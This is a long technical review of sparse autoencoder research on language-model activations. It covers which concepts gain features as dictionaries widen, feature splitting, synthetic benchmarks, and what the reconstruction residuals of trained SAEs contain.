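Equation 8 limits how closely a feature can align with a direction left in the residual, and a larger λ loosens the limit. For each feature and each of the 50 residual directions with the most variance, Dorrell found the smallest λ at which the pair stays within the limit. He then divided the largest of these values by the λ used in training. If the ratio is at most 1, the training penalty is large enough to explain why these directions remain in the residual.

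The training λ varied by token because the SAE's loss scaled each token's reconstruction error by the size of its activation. In the theory's units, the median λ on OpenWebText was 2.32, or about 3% of a typical activation's distance from the average.

Shrinkage provides a way to check this value. Relation (2) implies that the residual has a component of λ along the direction of every active feature. Dorrell measured this component and found a median of 2.38, with 90% of features between 2.07 and 2.70. The median differs from the expected value by less than 3%, the closest numerical agreement between the theory and a trained SAE in any of his tests. This confirms that the SAE shrinks its active features by about the predicted amount, but it doesn't show whether any concepts are missing.

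The ratios below include SAEs of different widths, from 768 to 24,576 features.

| Text | Required λ divided by training λ |
|---|---|
| OpenWebText, C4, and English, French and German Wikipedia | 0.19–0.35 |
| The Pile | 0.45–0.81 |
| Computer code | 1.0–1.9 |

The failure on code is marginal for the widest SAE, where four features exceed the limit by 1% to 5%, but clear for the narrowest, where 18 features exceed it by up to 90%. All of these features align with the residual's main direction, which runs from indentation spaces to fragments of variable names. On ordinary web text, most of them respond to formatting, such as rows of equals signs, or to the bytes that make up curly quotation marks. These SAEs leave code's strong indentation pattern in the residual, although encoding it would lower the loss.

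French and German fail the pair test but pass this one. The residual's standard deviation along its largest directions is 4 to 9 for these languages, compared with about 3 on OpenWebText, so the SAE misses more. But what it misses doesn't align with any feature closely enough to violate the condition. So a foreign-language concept can remain in the residual for the same reason as "is written in French" in the earlier example.

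An SAE can therefore have a low ratio and still miss a lot. The SAEs with 768 and 24,576 features both pass on OpenWebText. At layer 4, the ratio is only 0.78 even though the widest SAE leaves 77% of the variance in the residual. A single unusual token can also loosen the limit, as in the "yellow" example.

None of these tests measures relation (3), which forces "labrador" to leak into "dog". Testing it would require only the covariance between each feature's activation and the residual.

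### Word families in Pythia-160m

In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues tested their own threshold for hierarchical concepts, which predicts that children that differ little from one another will collapse into their parent. They first trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data, and in 12 of 16 settings the transition occurred within one active feature of the predicted point. In the other four, which had the largest families, the SAEs kept a parent feature and features for what distinguished each child.

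They then studied Pythia-160m, a small language model, using public TopK SAEs with 32,768 features. They took families of words from WordNet, a database that records relations such as "an apple is a fruit". Each family had 4 to 10 children that the model represents as single tokens. For each family, they estimated the threshold from the number of children and how much the children's activations differed. A low threshold should favour a shared parent direction.

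Zhang and colleagues chose their measure before looking at the results. They gave the SAE each family's words one at a time, noted the most active feature for each word, and calculated the share of words whose top feature was the family's most common one. They predicted that this share would have a correlation of −0.6 or lower with the threshold, but across 50 families the correlation was +0.41. A repeat on the larger Pythia-410m gave +0.49.

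Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the measure's dependence on family size. In a family of K words, the most common feature must win on at least one word, so the score can't fall below 1/K. Small families therefore score higher by chance, and they have higher estimated thresholds. After they subtracted this baseline, the correlations nearly vanished, so the corrected measure didn't support the theory either.

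They then developed a different measure, which compares how well the dictionary's directions match the family's shared direction with how well they match the directions of its individual children. They calculated the shared direction differently at layers 6 and 11, and chose both methods using the original 50 families. They fixed the procedure before testing it on new families. All the correlations below control for family size.

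| Layer | Correlation, original families | Correlation, new families | Number of new families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.681 | −0.605 | 75 |
| 11 | −0.933 | −0.914 | 41 |

The pattern was weaker at layer 9 and absent at layer 3. As a control, Zhang and colleagues replaced the children in each new family with words from other families. None of 500 such replacements produced a correlation as strong as the real one at either layer.

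The result on new families makes it unlikely that the correlation arose from trying many measures on the same data, but it is still weak evidence for the threshold. For a given family size, the estimated threshold depends only on how much the children's activations differ. The measure compares the dictionary with directions taken from those same activations, so part of the correlation could come from their geometry rather than a trade-off between error and sparsity. The randomised families make this less likely, but Zhang and colleagues did not match them to the real families on properties such as word frequency and similarity of meaning. They also did not vary the sparsity penalty, even though the threshold is a claim about that penalty.

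They also changed the model's activations directly at layer 6. Adding a family's shared direction raised the model's preference for the parent word by a median of 0.052, subtracting it lowered the preference by 0.047, and random directions had almost no effect. But adding a child's direction also raised the preference by 0.052. The model responds to "fruit" whether it has its own direction or is part of the direction for "apple", so we can't use this intervention to determine which of the two the dictionary contains.

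## Which concepts gain a feature as the dictionary grows?

As a dictionary grows, each new feature tends to represent whatever lowers the loss most. For the simplest kind of concept, that reduction depends only on the concept's frequency, its strength and the sparsity penalty.

### What a feature for one concept is worth

Suppose a concept occurs in a fraction p of inputs, always at strength a. It is independent of all other concepts, and its direction is perpendicular to theirs. Without a feature, it adds a² to the squared length of the residual each time it occurs, or pa² on average. (This leaves out the bias, which makes little difference for a rare concept.) With a feature, the best activation is a − λ, so the concept adds λ² to the squared error and 2λ(a − λ) to the penalty. The feature therefore lowers the average loss by

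p(a − λ)²

If a is no larger than λ, the best activation is zero and the feature doesn't lower the loss at all.

The frequencies and strengths below are invented, but they show how the ranking works.

| Concept | Frequency | Strength | Reduction at λ = 0.01 | Reduction at λ = 0.1 | Reduction at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is written in French | 10% | 1 | 0.098 | 0.081 | 0.064 |
| Mentions chess | 0.1% | 1 | 0.00098 | 0.00081 | 0.00064 |
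| Is formal in tone | 10% | 0.15 | 0.00196 | 0.00025 | 0 |

"French" gains a feature first at every sparsity penalty λ. At λ = 0.1, a feature for "chess" reduces the loss more than one for "formal", although "formal" occurs a hundred times as often. At λ = 0.01, the feature for "formal" reduces it more, so the penalty affects which concepts gain a feature as well as how many features fire on each input. At λ = 0.2, a feature for "formal" alone doesn't reduce the loss, however wide the dictionary is.

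With a free bias, the reduction in loss becomes p(1 − p)(a − λ/(1 − p))². At λ = 0.1, this is 0.141 for "dog", which appears in a quarter of inputs, and 0.071 for "French", which appears in a tenth. This is why the one-feature dictionary in the earlier example had a lower loss when it represented "dog".

Concepts also compete with combinations of concepts that already have features. Suppose "is about food", like "French", occurs in 10% of inputs at strength 1, and the two occur together in 1% of inputs. At λ = 0.1, a feature for the combination lowers the loss by 0.107 on each input where both occur, as in Till's example, or by 0.00107 averaged over all inputs. That is more than the 0.00081 for "chess". Twenty common concepts of this kind form 190 pairs, and a feature for any of these pairs would lower the average loss by more than the first feature for "chess".

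### How much of the long tail gets a feature

If concepts have similar strengths and their combinations don't interfere, features should go to the most frequent concepts first. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the i-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/i. If concept frequencies do too, a concept that is ten times rarer needs a dictionary ten times as wide. SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 showed a systematic relationship between a concept's frequency and the dictionary size needed to give it a feature. But measuring the share of all concepts that have features requires a complete list of concepts, which only synthetic data can provide.

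Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations from 3,200 independent concepts with random directions in 100 dimensions. Concept strengths were close to 1, and frequencies ranged from 6% down to about 1 in 300,000, with about 20 concepts present on an average input. The researchers then trained SAEs with 3,200 features, enough for every concept, and a target of 20 active features. They looked for concepts whose direction matched some feature's, using a cosine cutoff of 0.8.

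All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK matched 43% of the concepts, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka matched 7–9%. In every design, almost all the matched concepts were among the most frequent.

With frequencies spread in this way, the most common 8% of concepts account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct much of the data while missing most concepts. The unmatched features may represent combinations of concepts, since two concepts that each occur in 6% of inputs occur together about a thousand times as often as the rarest single concept.

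Frequency can't be the only obstacle, though. When Korznikov and colleagues gave every concept the same frequency, 0.625%, TopK matched 99.9% of them, but the other three designs still matched almost none; BatchTopK, for example, matched 3 out of 3,200. The researchers attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active features for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

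The data also had unusually many concepts present for the number of dimensions. With 20 concepts present in 100 dimensions, the other concepts add a typical error of about 0.45 to a measurement along one concept's direction, nearly half that concept's strength. If 100 concepts with random directions were present in Gemma-2-2b's 2,304 dimensions, the error would be about 0.2. No one knows how many concepts are present in a real activation, so the 7–9% isn't an estimate of concept coverage in language models.

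*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger benchmark, with 16,384 synthetic concepts in 768 dimensions and frequencies from 0.05% to 40%. Many of the concepts are correlated, and 10,880 belong to strict hierarchies. The recommended dictionary has 4,096 features, so at most a quarter of the concepts can have their own feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe that dictionaries for language models also always have fewer features than there are concepts.

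Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each SAE feature to the concept with the closest direction and measure how well the feature detects it. The best SAEs, which used the Matryoshka design, averaged an F1 of about 0.88, while supervised linear probes on the activations averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent concepts.

The F1 score is an average over features, so it leaves out the 12,288 or more concepts that have no feature. A dictionary could score well while representing only a few concepts several times each, so the benchmark also counts how many different concepts the features match. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses similar scores to judge the tests that researchers apply to real SAEs. It can show whether those tests reward good features, but a good feature score doesn't guarantee broad coverage.

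Tests on real models can be even less informative. On Gemma-2-2b, Korznikov and colleagues kept the cosine between each feature's direction and its random starting point at 0.8 or higher during training. The constrained SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary ones, and scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90. This constraint still allows some alignment, since a feature can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to its starting point. But if features can score almost as well when they aren't free to align with the network's concepts, a high score is weak evidence of alignment.

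### New concepts and refinements of old ones

Bussmann and Leask (*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*) compared SAEs of different widths, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, to see what the extra features in a wider dictionary do. Each doubling of the width reduced the squared error, but by less than the one before.

| Features | Squared error | Reduction from the previous width |
|---|---|---|
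| 768 | 2.72 | – |
| 1,536 | 2.22 | 0.50 |
| 3,072 | 1.89 | 0.33 |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 0.26 |
| 12,288 | 1.46 | 0.18 |
| 24,576 | 1.33 | 0.13 |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | 0.12 |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 0.07 |

If each new feature represented the next most frequent concept, and frequencies followed Zipf's law, each doubling of the dictionary would lower the error by about the same amount. The reductions shrink instead, which could mean that the remaining concepts are rarer or weaker than this assumes, or that more of the new features refine concepts the SAE already represents. The errors alone can't distinguish these explanations.

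Bussmann and Leask compared each feature in the 1,536-feature SAE with the closest direction in the 768-feature SAE. If the cosine similarity was 0.7 or less, they called the feature novel. Otherwise they called it a reconstruction feature, meaning that it represents similar information to an existing one. For example, a feature for "make sure" was novel because its closest match, which responded to words such as "suggest" and "note", had a cosine similarity of 0.35.

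They then added the new features to the narrower SAE one at a time, without retraining it.

| Type of feature | Lowers the error | Raises the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (879) | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel features lowered the error by almost 10%, about half the improvement from training the wider SAE. The post says about 35% of the features are novel, but the share calculated from these counts is 43%.

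The dog example suggests why the effect changes sign at a cosine of about 0.7. Suppose the narrow SAE has a feature for "dog", and the wider one also has a merged feature for "labrador that is a dog". Let "dog" have strength 1 and "labrador" strength c. With only the "dog" feature, the squared error on a labrador is c². Adding the merged feature gives the right amount of "labrador" but twice the right amount of "dog", because both features include it, so the error becomes 1. Adding it helps only if c is greater than 1, which means the merged feature's cosine with "dog" is below 1/√2, or about 0.71. Bussmann and Leask had chosen 0.7 partly because the effect seemed to reverse around there.

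The same calculation shows that the labels "novel" and "reconstruction" don't indicate whether a feature adds a new concept. The merged feature always adds "labrador", which the narrow dictionary lacked, and always duplicates "dog". The cosine only measures which part is stronger. If "labrador" has strength 3, the feature counts as novel, even though "dog" no longer covers labradors once the feature is added to the dictionary.

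Bussmann and Leask also built wider dictionaries from novel features alone. After they retrained the directions of one with 40,214 features, it had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. This isn't a fair comparison, because the combined dictionaries have many more active features per input. At around 10,000 features, a combined dictionary averaged 110 active features, while an ordinary SAE of similar width averaged 44. The combined dictionaries have more because they leave out the reconstruction features, which keep the number low in ordinary SAEs.

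*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) uses this comparison to argue that no dictionary size gives the network's basic units, because a narrow dictionary omits concepts and a wide one contains features that can be broken down further. The paper breaks them down with a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", trained on the feature directions of the first. The meta-SAE has 2,304 features and rebuilds each direction from about four of them. These features are interpretable and resemble those of an ordinary SAE of about the same size.

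We would expect this if many features in a wide dictionary were combinations. A meta-SAE could split "labrador that is a dog" into "labrador" and "dog". But the meta-SAE is also trained for sparsity, like the first SAE, so its parts aren't necessarily the network's units either. A narrower meta-SAE might join some of these parts, and a wider one might split them again.

### Where splitting stops

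Dorrell works out that when the number of features is unlimited, an optimal dictionary never needs more than one active feature per input. As with "labrador that is a dog", if two features with different directions fire on an input, a single feature that points straight from the bias to the reconstruction gives the same output with less total activation.

Inputs can still share a feature if they lie on the same ray starting at the bias. A concept that occurs alone at different strengths, for example, needs only one feature. In Dorrell's solution, the activation on each input is that input's distance from the bias minus λ, so an input closer to the bias than λ needs no feature. With a negligible penalty, the best bias is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the inputs. The minimum width is then the number of rays needed to reach every input.

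In the dog example, most inputs contain no dog, so the bias is at the origin. Labradors lie on one ray and the other dogs on another. The optimal dictionary has two features, "labrador that is a dog" and "dog, but not a labrador", and widening it doesn't change this. A general "dog" feature would raise the loss.

The "dog" feature loses more inputs when the network encodes unrelated concepts too. Suppose each additional concept occurs in 10% of inputs, independently and at strength 1, in a direction perpendicular to the rest. With a negligible penalty, the wide limit is:

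| Additional concepts | Features | Recall of the "dog" feature | Features needed to detect every dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 80% | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 72% | 4 |
| 2 | 11 | 65% | 8 |
| 3 | 23 | 58% | 16 |

If the one additional concept is "French", the dictionary has separate features for French text about a labrador, French text about another dog, and French text without a dog. The "dog" feature therefore doesn't activate on French text about poodles, even though French isn't a type of dog. Widening the dictionary further adds more specific features but doesn't restore a general "dog" feature. If the strengths of two concepts vary independently, each ratio between them gives a different direction, so splitting can continue indefinitely.

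A concept too weak for its own feature can enter the dictionary through its combinations with other concepts. Suppose "formal" has strength 0.08 and λ = 0.1. A feature for "formal" alone would never fire. But formal French text has a slightly different direction from other French text, and a separate feature for it lowers the loss by 0.006 on each formal French input. At the limit, the dictionary has features for combinations that include "formal" but no feature for "formal" alone.

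Dorrell tested the ray argument by training a dictionary with 30 features on two-dimensional data in the shape of a cross. Only four features ever fired, one for each arm.

He also gives a test for whether a dictionary has reached the limit. If the residual is longer than λ on any input, another feature could lower the loss. If it isn't, and the dictionary is already a local optimum, no other dictionary of any width does better. The GPT-2 SAE with 24,576 features is far from this point. It leaves 14% of the variance unexplained, so the length of a typical residual is about 37% of the activation's distance from the average. The threshold λ is about 3% of that distance, so the residual is around twelve times too long. The wide limit shows which way extra features pull the dictionary, but SAEs of practical width will only get part of the way there.

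### Variables that are usually active

The concepts discussed so far are absent from most inputs, but other variables, such as a word's position in a passage, have a value on every input. If a variable varies along one direction, the geometric median is the ordinary median, and the number of features needed follows from the ray argument. If more than half of the inputs have the variable's lowest value, the bias is at that value and one feature covers the other values. If the values are spread out on both sides of the median, the dictionary needs two features that point in opposite directions.

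For a variable spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single feature that starts at 0 has an average activation of 0.5. Two opposite features that start at 0.5 have an average total activation of 0.25, which halves the penalty for the same reconstruction. Values on one side of the median all lie along the same ray, so even a cluster of very high values doesn't need its own feature. Dorrell confirmed this by fitting ten features to one variable and finding that only two became active.

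His result explains why Sun and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 models learn "dense" features that fire on 10–50% of inputs and form opposite pairs. The pairs disappeared when the team used an activation function that allows negative values, because one feature could then cover both sides. The 50% ceiling also fits the theory, since neither side of a median can contain more than half of the inputs.

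Two features together fully represent such a variable, each inactive on about half of the inputs, so a search for a single feature that tracks it will fail. An on-off concept that is present in 70% of inputs is even easier to overlook, because the bias includes the concept and the dictionary needs only a feature for its absence. That feature fires on the other 30% of inputs and subtracts the concept's direction.

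### Curved families of values

If a concept's values lie around a circle, like the days of the week, and the bias is at the centre, every value has its own ray. Three evenly spaced features are enough to reconstruct every point on the circle, but adding more features reduces the total activation. Without shrinkage, a point at distance 1 needs the following average activation:

| Features around the circle | Average total activation |
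|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 7 | 1.07 |
| 12 | 1.02 |
| 24 | 1.01 |

The minimum is 1, and each extra feature brings the average slightly closer to it. The gains shrink quickly, but a common family of values can still gain features before rare concepts do. If the family occurs in 10% of inputs and λ is 0.1, a thirteenth feature on the circle lowers the loss by about 0.00006. A feature for an independent concept of strength 1 lowers the loss by more only if the concept occurs in at least 1 in 13,000 inputs. So a dictionary might have many features for a circle and none for a rarer concept.

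The weekday feature in SAEs trained on GPT-2 splits in this way. In the comments on their post, Bussmann and Leask report that the SAE with 768 features has one feature for weekdays, while the one with 49,152 has separate features for individual days. The smaller SAE's weekday direction is close to the average of the individual days' directions, as expected of a feature that has to reconstruct all of them. Bussmann and Leask also found features that fire on several days.

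One commenter had predicted that the day-of-the-week feature would split into three, enough to cover a plane, and then into seven. Splitting by day should stop there, because seven days give only seven main rays. For a continuous variable such as the time of day, splitting would have no such stopping point. The number of features on the curve would then depend on the dictionary's width and how often the family occurs, so we could infer little from it about how many concepts the network has.

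Current benchmarks with known concepts can't show how often this happens. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each concept in their benchmark a single direction. They hope to add curved families but expect evaluation to be hard, because it isn't obvious what should count as recovering a curve.

### Concepts that cancel out in the activation

More features can't help if the activation no longer distinguishes the concepts. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study SAEs that encode and decode with the same directions and have no sparsity penalty, and find that concepts can still shrink or vanish. This shrinkage comes from interference between concepts, so it differs from the shrinkage caused by λ.

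In one of their examples, the network stores three concepts in two dimensions. The first has its own axis, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second axis. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), because the second coordinate is 1.0 − 0.8. The best SAE of this kind returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second concept, which was the strongest, now appears weaker than the first, and the third doesn't appear at all.

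The residual in this example is exactly zero. The network would have produced the same activation if the second concept had strength 0.2 and the third were absent. No dictionary of any width can distinguish the two cases, and neither can any later layer that receives only this vector. The network's own encoding has lost the information here, although Cui and colleagues present this as a limit of SAEs.

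Their second example has three concepts 120 degrees apart, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Equal amounts of the three cancel, so the activation is the same as if the strengths were 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Ideal dictionary learning with a negligible penalty would return those values, but the one-pass encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0, and leaves a residual of length 0.17. The network's encoding removed 0.3 of each concept, and the one-pass encoder missed some of what remained.

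Cui and colleagues prove that these problems disappear when concepts are so rare that almost no input contains more than one. The best SAE with one feature per concept then recovers them all, provided that no two concept directions have a positive dot product. This condition limits how many concepts there can be, and their synthetic test, with 200 concepts in 20 dimensions, exceeds that limit. Even there, fewer concepts activated the same feature as the concepts became rarer.

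*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a different training algorithm recovered almost all concepts under similarly sparse conditions, with each concept occurring only about 73 times in 100,000 inputs. The synthetic data had 4,096 concepts in 128 dimensions, but only three appeared in each input, so the typical interference was about 0.12, compared with 0.45 in the test by Korznikov and colleagues. All the concepts were also equally common, so none competed with much more frequent ones for a feature.

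## What do the residuals of trained SAEs contain?

The GPT-2 SAE that Dorrell tested leaves 14% of the activations' variance in its residual, but that figure doesn't tell us how much of the 14% consists of missing concepts. A residual can contain at least four things:

- Shrinkage. A little of "dog" remains even though "dog" has a feature.
- Concepts without a feature, such as "labrador" in a dictionary that has only "dog".
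- Dense structure, meaning any part of the activation that isn't a sum of a few directions. Random noise is the simplest example.
- The SAE's own mistakes. If the encoder activates "dog" on a wolf, the reconstruction contains some "dog" that the activation lacked, and the residual contains the same amount with a minus sign.

The residual doesn't always contain the concepts an SAE misses. When two concepts cancel in the activation, as in the example from Cui and colleagues, the residual can be exactly zero.

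The case for dense structure comes partly from how slowly residuals shrink. Gao and colleagues (2024) found that as SAEs get wider, their reconstruction error falls towards a floor above zero, and they suspected that part of each activation resembles noise. Shi and colleagues describe a control in which SAEs were trained on pure Gaussian noise. The fitted exponents imply that making the dictionary ten times as wide lowers the error by about 9% on noise and 45% on GPT-2 activations, leaving aside any floor. An SAE can hardly compress noise, so a noisy component in the activations would produce such a floor.

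### Predicting the residual from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate these contents with linear regression. They used 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. Of the remaining 247,000 activations, they used 150,000 to fit the regressions and the rest to test them.

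For each SAE they fitted two predictions from the original activation x:

e ≈ Bx + c  and  ‖e‖² ≈ a·x + c′

The first predicts the whole residual vector, and the second predicts only its squared length. The score for both is R², the share of variance that the prediction accounts for.

"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" reports that a linear map from the model's activation predicts about half of the SAE's residual vector and over 90% of the variation in its length. For the vector, R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 and fell as SAEs became wider or used more active features. For the squared length, it was mostly between 0.70 and 0.95, with lower values in the first and last few layers. The length of a small SAE's residual also predicts the length of a larger one's, so the tokens that wide SAEs reconstruct poorly are mostly the same ones that narrow SAEs do.

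As Shi and colleagues point out, the "about half" figure is an average of R² over the residual's coordinates that ignores how much each one varies, so it can differ from the share of total variance explained. If one coordinate has variance 1 and an R² of 0.9, and another has variance 9 and an R² of 0.1, the average is 0.5, but the map accounts for only 18% of the total variance.

The residual's length is informative because it should be predictable from the activation x if the residual consists of missing concepts. Suppose the dictionary lacks "labrador", which always has strength 1, and "French", which always has strength 2, and all the concepts' directions are perpendicular. Let a be the "labrador" direction plus twice the "French" direction. Then a·x is 1 when only "labrador" is missing from the reconstruction, 4 when only "French" is, and 5 when both are, and each value equals the squared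 length of the residual. The match becomes approximate when strengths vary or directions overlap slightly.

### The linear and nonlinear parts

Engels and colleagues call Bx + c the linear error and the rest of the residual the nonlinear error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, as the dictionary grew with the number of active features held fixed, the linear error shrank but the nonlinear error stayed at roughly the same share of the activation's variance. The same pattern held for individual tokens.

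For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted a curve to the total unexplained variance, 0.186 + 2.708 × width^−0.317. It gives these values:

| Features | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% |
| 131,072 | 25% |
| 1,048,576 | 22% |
| Unlimited | 19% |

In the SAE with about 16,000 features, linear and nonlinear error each made up roughly 16% of the variance. If the nonlinear error stays at that level, linear error would still make up around 3% of the variance at unlimited width. Engels and colleagues attribute that 3% to dense structure, and the rest of the linear error to concepts that a wider SAE would learn. This estimate relies on extrapolating well past the widest SAE, and in other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat as the SAEs got wider.

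They offer further evidence that the nonlinear part holds fewer unlearned concepts. Its length is noticeably harder to predict from the activation than the length of the linear part. It is also harder to compress. A new SAE trained on the linear error of the 16,000-feature SAE left 54% of the variance unexplained, while one trained on the nonlinear error left 59%. A language model then described each new feature and used the description to predict where the feature fires. Its predictions were about five percentage points better for features from the linear part.

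These gaps are small. The SAE trained on nonlinear error still explained 41% of the variance, and its features were nearly as easy to describe. This is compatible with "fewer" missing concepts, but it makes it unlikely that there are none.

To test whether encoder mistakes make up most of the nonlinear error, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower method that picks the active features one at a time for each input. With the same number of active features, the total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. So choosing better activations for the existing features doesn't remove the nonlinear error, at least with this greedy search, though the features' directions could still be wrong.

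The outputs of SAEs on the preceding layer and on the attention and feed-forward components predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, so the error is not simply noise that arises at this layer.

### Why a predictable residual need not be a missing concept

In the earlier example, shrinkage left 0.1 of "dog" in the residual on every dog input. A linear map predicts this residual perfectly from the activation, although no concept is missing from the SAE.

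Engels and colleagues checked whether their map was only undoing such shrinkage. If it were, the cosine between the predicted residual and the activation would be near 1, but they found about 0.5. This rules out uniform shrinkage, but not shrinkage that affects some concepts proportionally more than others.

They also note that Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. This is weaker evidence of shrinkage than it seems, because an SAE that misses about a fifth of the activation's squared length can fall 10% short even if none of its features shrinks. When the residual is perpendicular to the reconstruction, their squared lengths add up to that of the activation, so a reconstruction with 90% of the length leaves 19% of the squared length in the residual. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) measured shrinkage more directly in *Resurrecting the Salmon* by finding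 the single factor that best rescales the reconstructions. For Gemma Scope, this factor was close to 1.

Dense structure can be predictable too. If a quantity varies along one direction on every token and the SAE leaves it out, a linear map can predict it from the activation. We could call that quantity a concept, but it isn't limited to a few inputs.

Overlapping directions can also cause the reverse error, making a missing concept look nonlinear. In the earlier example of three concepts at 120 degrees in a plane, suppose the concepts are equally common and so rare that they almost never occur together, and that the dictionary lacks only the third. The residual is then the third concept at full strength when that concept is present, and zero otherwise. The best linear map predicts 2/3 of the third concept when it is present and −1/3 when either of the others is. This gives an R² of 2/3,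 so a third of the residual counts as nonlinear error even though the residual contains only the missing concept.

The problem gets worse when there are many more concepts than dimensions. Suppose the directions are evenly spread, the concepts are equally common and strong, and a large share f of them is missing. The best linear prediction of the residual is then f times the activation, so the linear error is f² of the activation's variance and the nonlinear error is f(1 − f). If half the concepts are missing, half of the residual counts as nonlinear, even though there is no dense structure and the SAE makes no mistakes.

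Engels and colleagues saw this in a synthetic test. They summed 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions and imitated an SAE by leaving some out. The variance left over followed a parabola that peaked in the middle, the shape of f(1 − f), although they had expected the linear map to recover whatever they removed. They suggest that random vectors lack the structure of real ones.

They had more success with real feature directions. They used the output of a Gemma Scope SAE as the "activation", so that they knew every feature in it, and passed it through the same SAE with some features removed. Then they added noise to the activation, to imitate dense structure, or to the reconstruction, to imitate the SAE's mistakes. Their estimate of dense structure correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activation, and their estimate of the SAE's mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the noise added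 to the reconstruction.

The split works when a linear map can separate the missing directions from the learned ones, as it apparently could for that SAE's own features. It is unknown whether a linear map can do this for concepts that no SAE has learned. The 16,000-feature SAE misses 31% of the variance. If the missing directions were spread evenly, 31% of its residual would be predictable, but Engels and colleagues measured about half. The missing concepts may therefore lie partly in directions of their own, but some of the nonlinear error could still consist of missing concepts.

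### Training on a single domain

If much of the linear error consists of concepts left out because the SAE has too few features, an SAE with fewer concepts to represent should have less linear error. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B using only medical text (about 195,000 exam questions and research summaries, or roughly 50 million tokens). They compared these SAEs with those of Gemma Scope, which were trained on general text.

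The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance. For Gemma 2 9B, the direction and length of their residuals were both less predictable from the activation, across widths and sparsity levels. The nonlinear error was larger as a share of the activation's variance. Since the total residual was smaller, the whole improvement must have come from reducing the linear part of the error.

The features also changed. The medical SAEs had separate features for infectious mononucleosis, the sense of taste and the hair cells of the inner ear. Many of the Gemma Scope features that O'Neill and colleagues list for the same text respond to common words such as "often", "get" and "used".

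This fits the idea that general SAEs leave out rare concepts because they use their features for other concepts. But the smaller residual alone could explain part of the fall in predictability. In the calculation with evenly spread directions, R² equals the share of variance that the SAE misses, so it falls whenever reconstruction improves. The results don't establish O'Neill and colleagues' stronger conclusion that a domain SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature its domain requires, because the nonlinear error may also contain missing concepts.

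Specialising an SAE in one domain can make it reconstruct other text less well. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, took an SAE trained on general educational web pages and trained it further on chemistry. Its explained variance rose from 57% to 84% on chemistry but fell from 72% to 45% on general text.

### Training a second SAE on the residual

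Koriagin and colleagues therefore left the general SAE unchanged and trained a small second one to reconstruct its residual on a chosen kind of text. The second SAE has no output bias and 1,024 features, about five of which are active on a typical token. To reconstruct an activation, they add the outputs of the two SAEs. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that such a sum is equivalent to joining the two SAEs' features into one dictionary.

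The second SAE had these effects for layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B. The loss is the language model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

| Text | Unexplained variance, first SAE | Unexplained variance, both | Loss, first SAE | Loss, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 54.5% | 27.5% | 4.72 | 2.06 |
| Chemistry | 42.9% | 28.4% | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| UN debates | 30.7% | 22.6% | 2.46 | 2.28 |

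On Russian text, five extra active features per token remove half of the residual. A sparse dictionary would be unlikely to do that if the residual were mostly noise, so these residuals contain a lot of learnable structure. The gain depends on what the first SAE already covers. With a public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, the unexplained variance on Russian text fell only from 34% to 29%.

Koriagin and colleagues compared five of the chemistry features with their closest matches in the general dictionary. For a feature that responds to oxygen in chemical contexts, the closest matches responded to numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk, so this concept seems to be new. For a feature that responds to energy values in chemistry, the closest match already responded to terms for chemical reactions, so this feature looks more like a refinement.

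They also report that descriptions of the second SAE's features were more accurate, averaging 0.75 compared with 0.67 for the general SAE. But they scored the second SAE's descriptions on chemistry text and the general SAE's on general text, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

The gain doesn't require training on the residual. Adding 1,024 new features to the general SAE and training only those on the whole activation explained as much variance as the residual method on UN debates and slightly more on chemistry and Russian, with a few more features active. The residual method's advantage is that it interferes less with the reconstruction of general text, but only with enough training. Second SAEs trained on fewer than 100 million tokens lowered the explained variance on general text by up to 31%.

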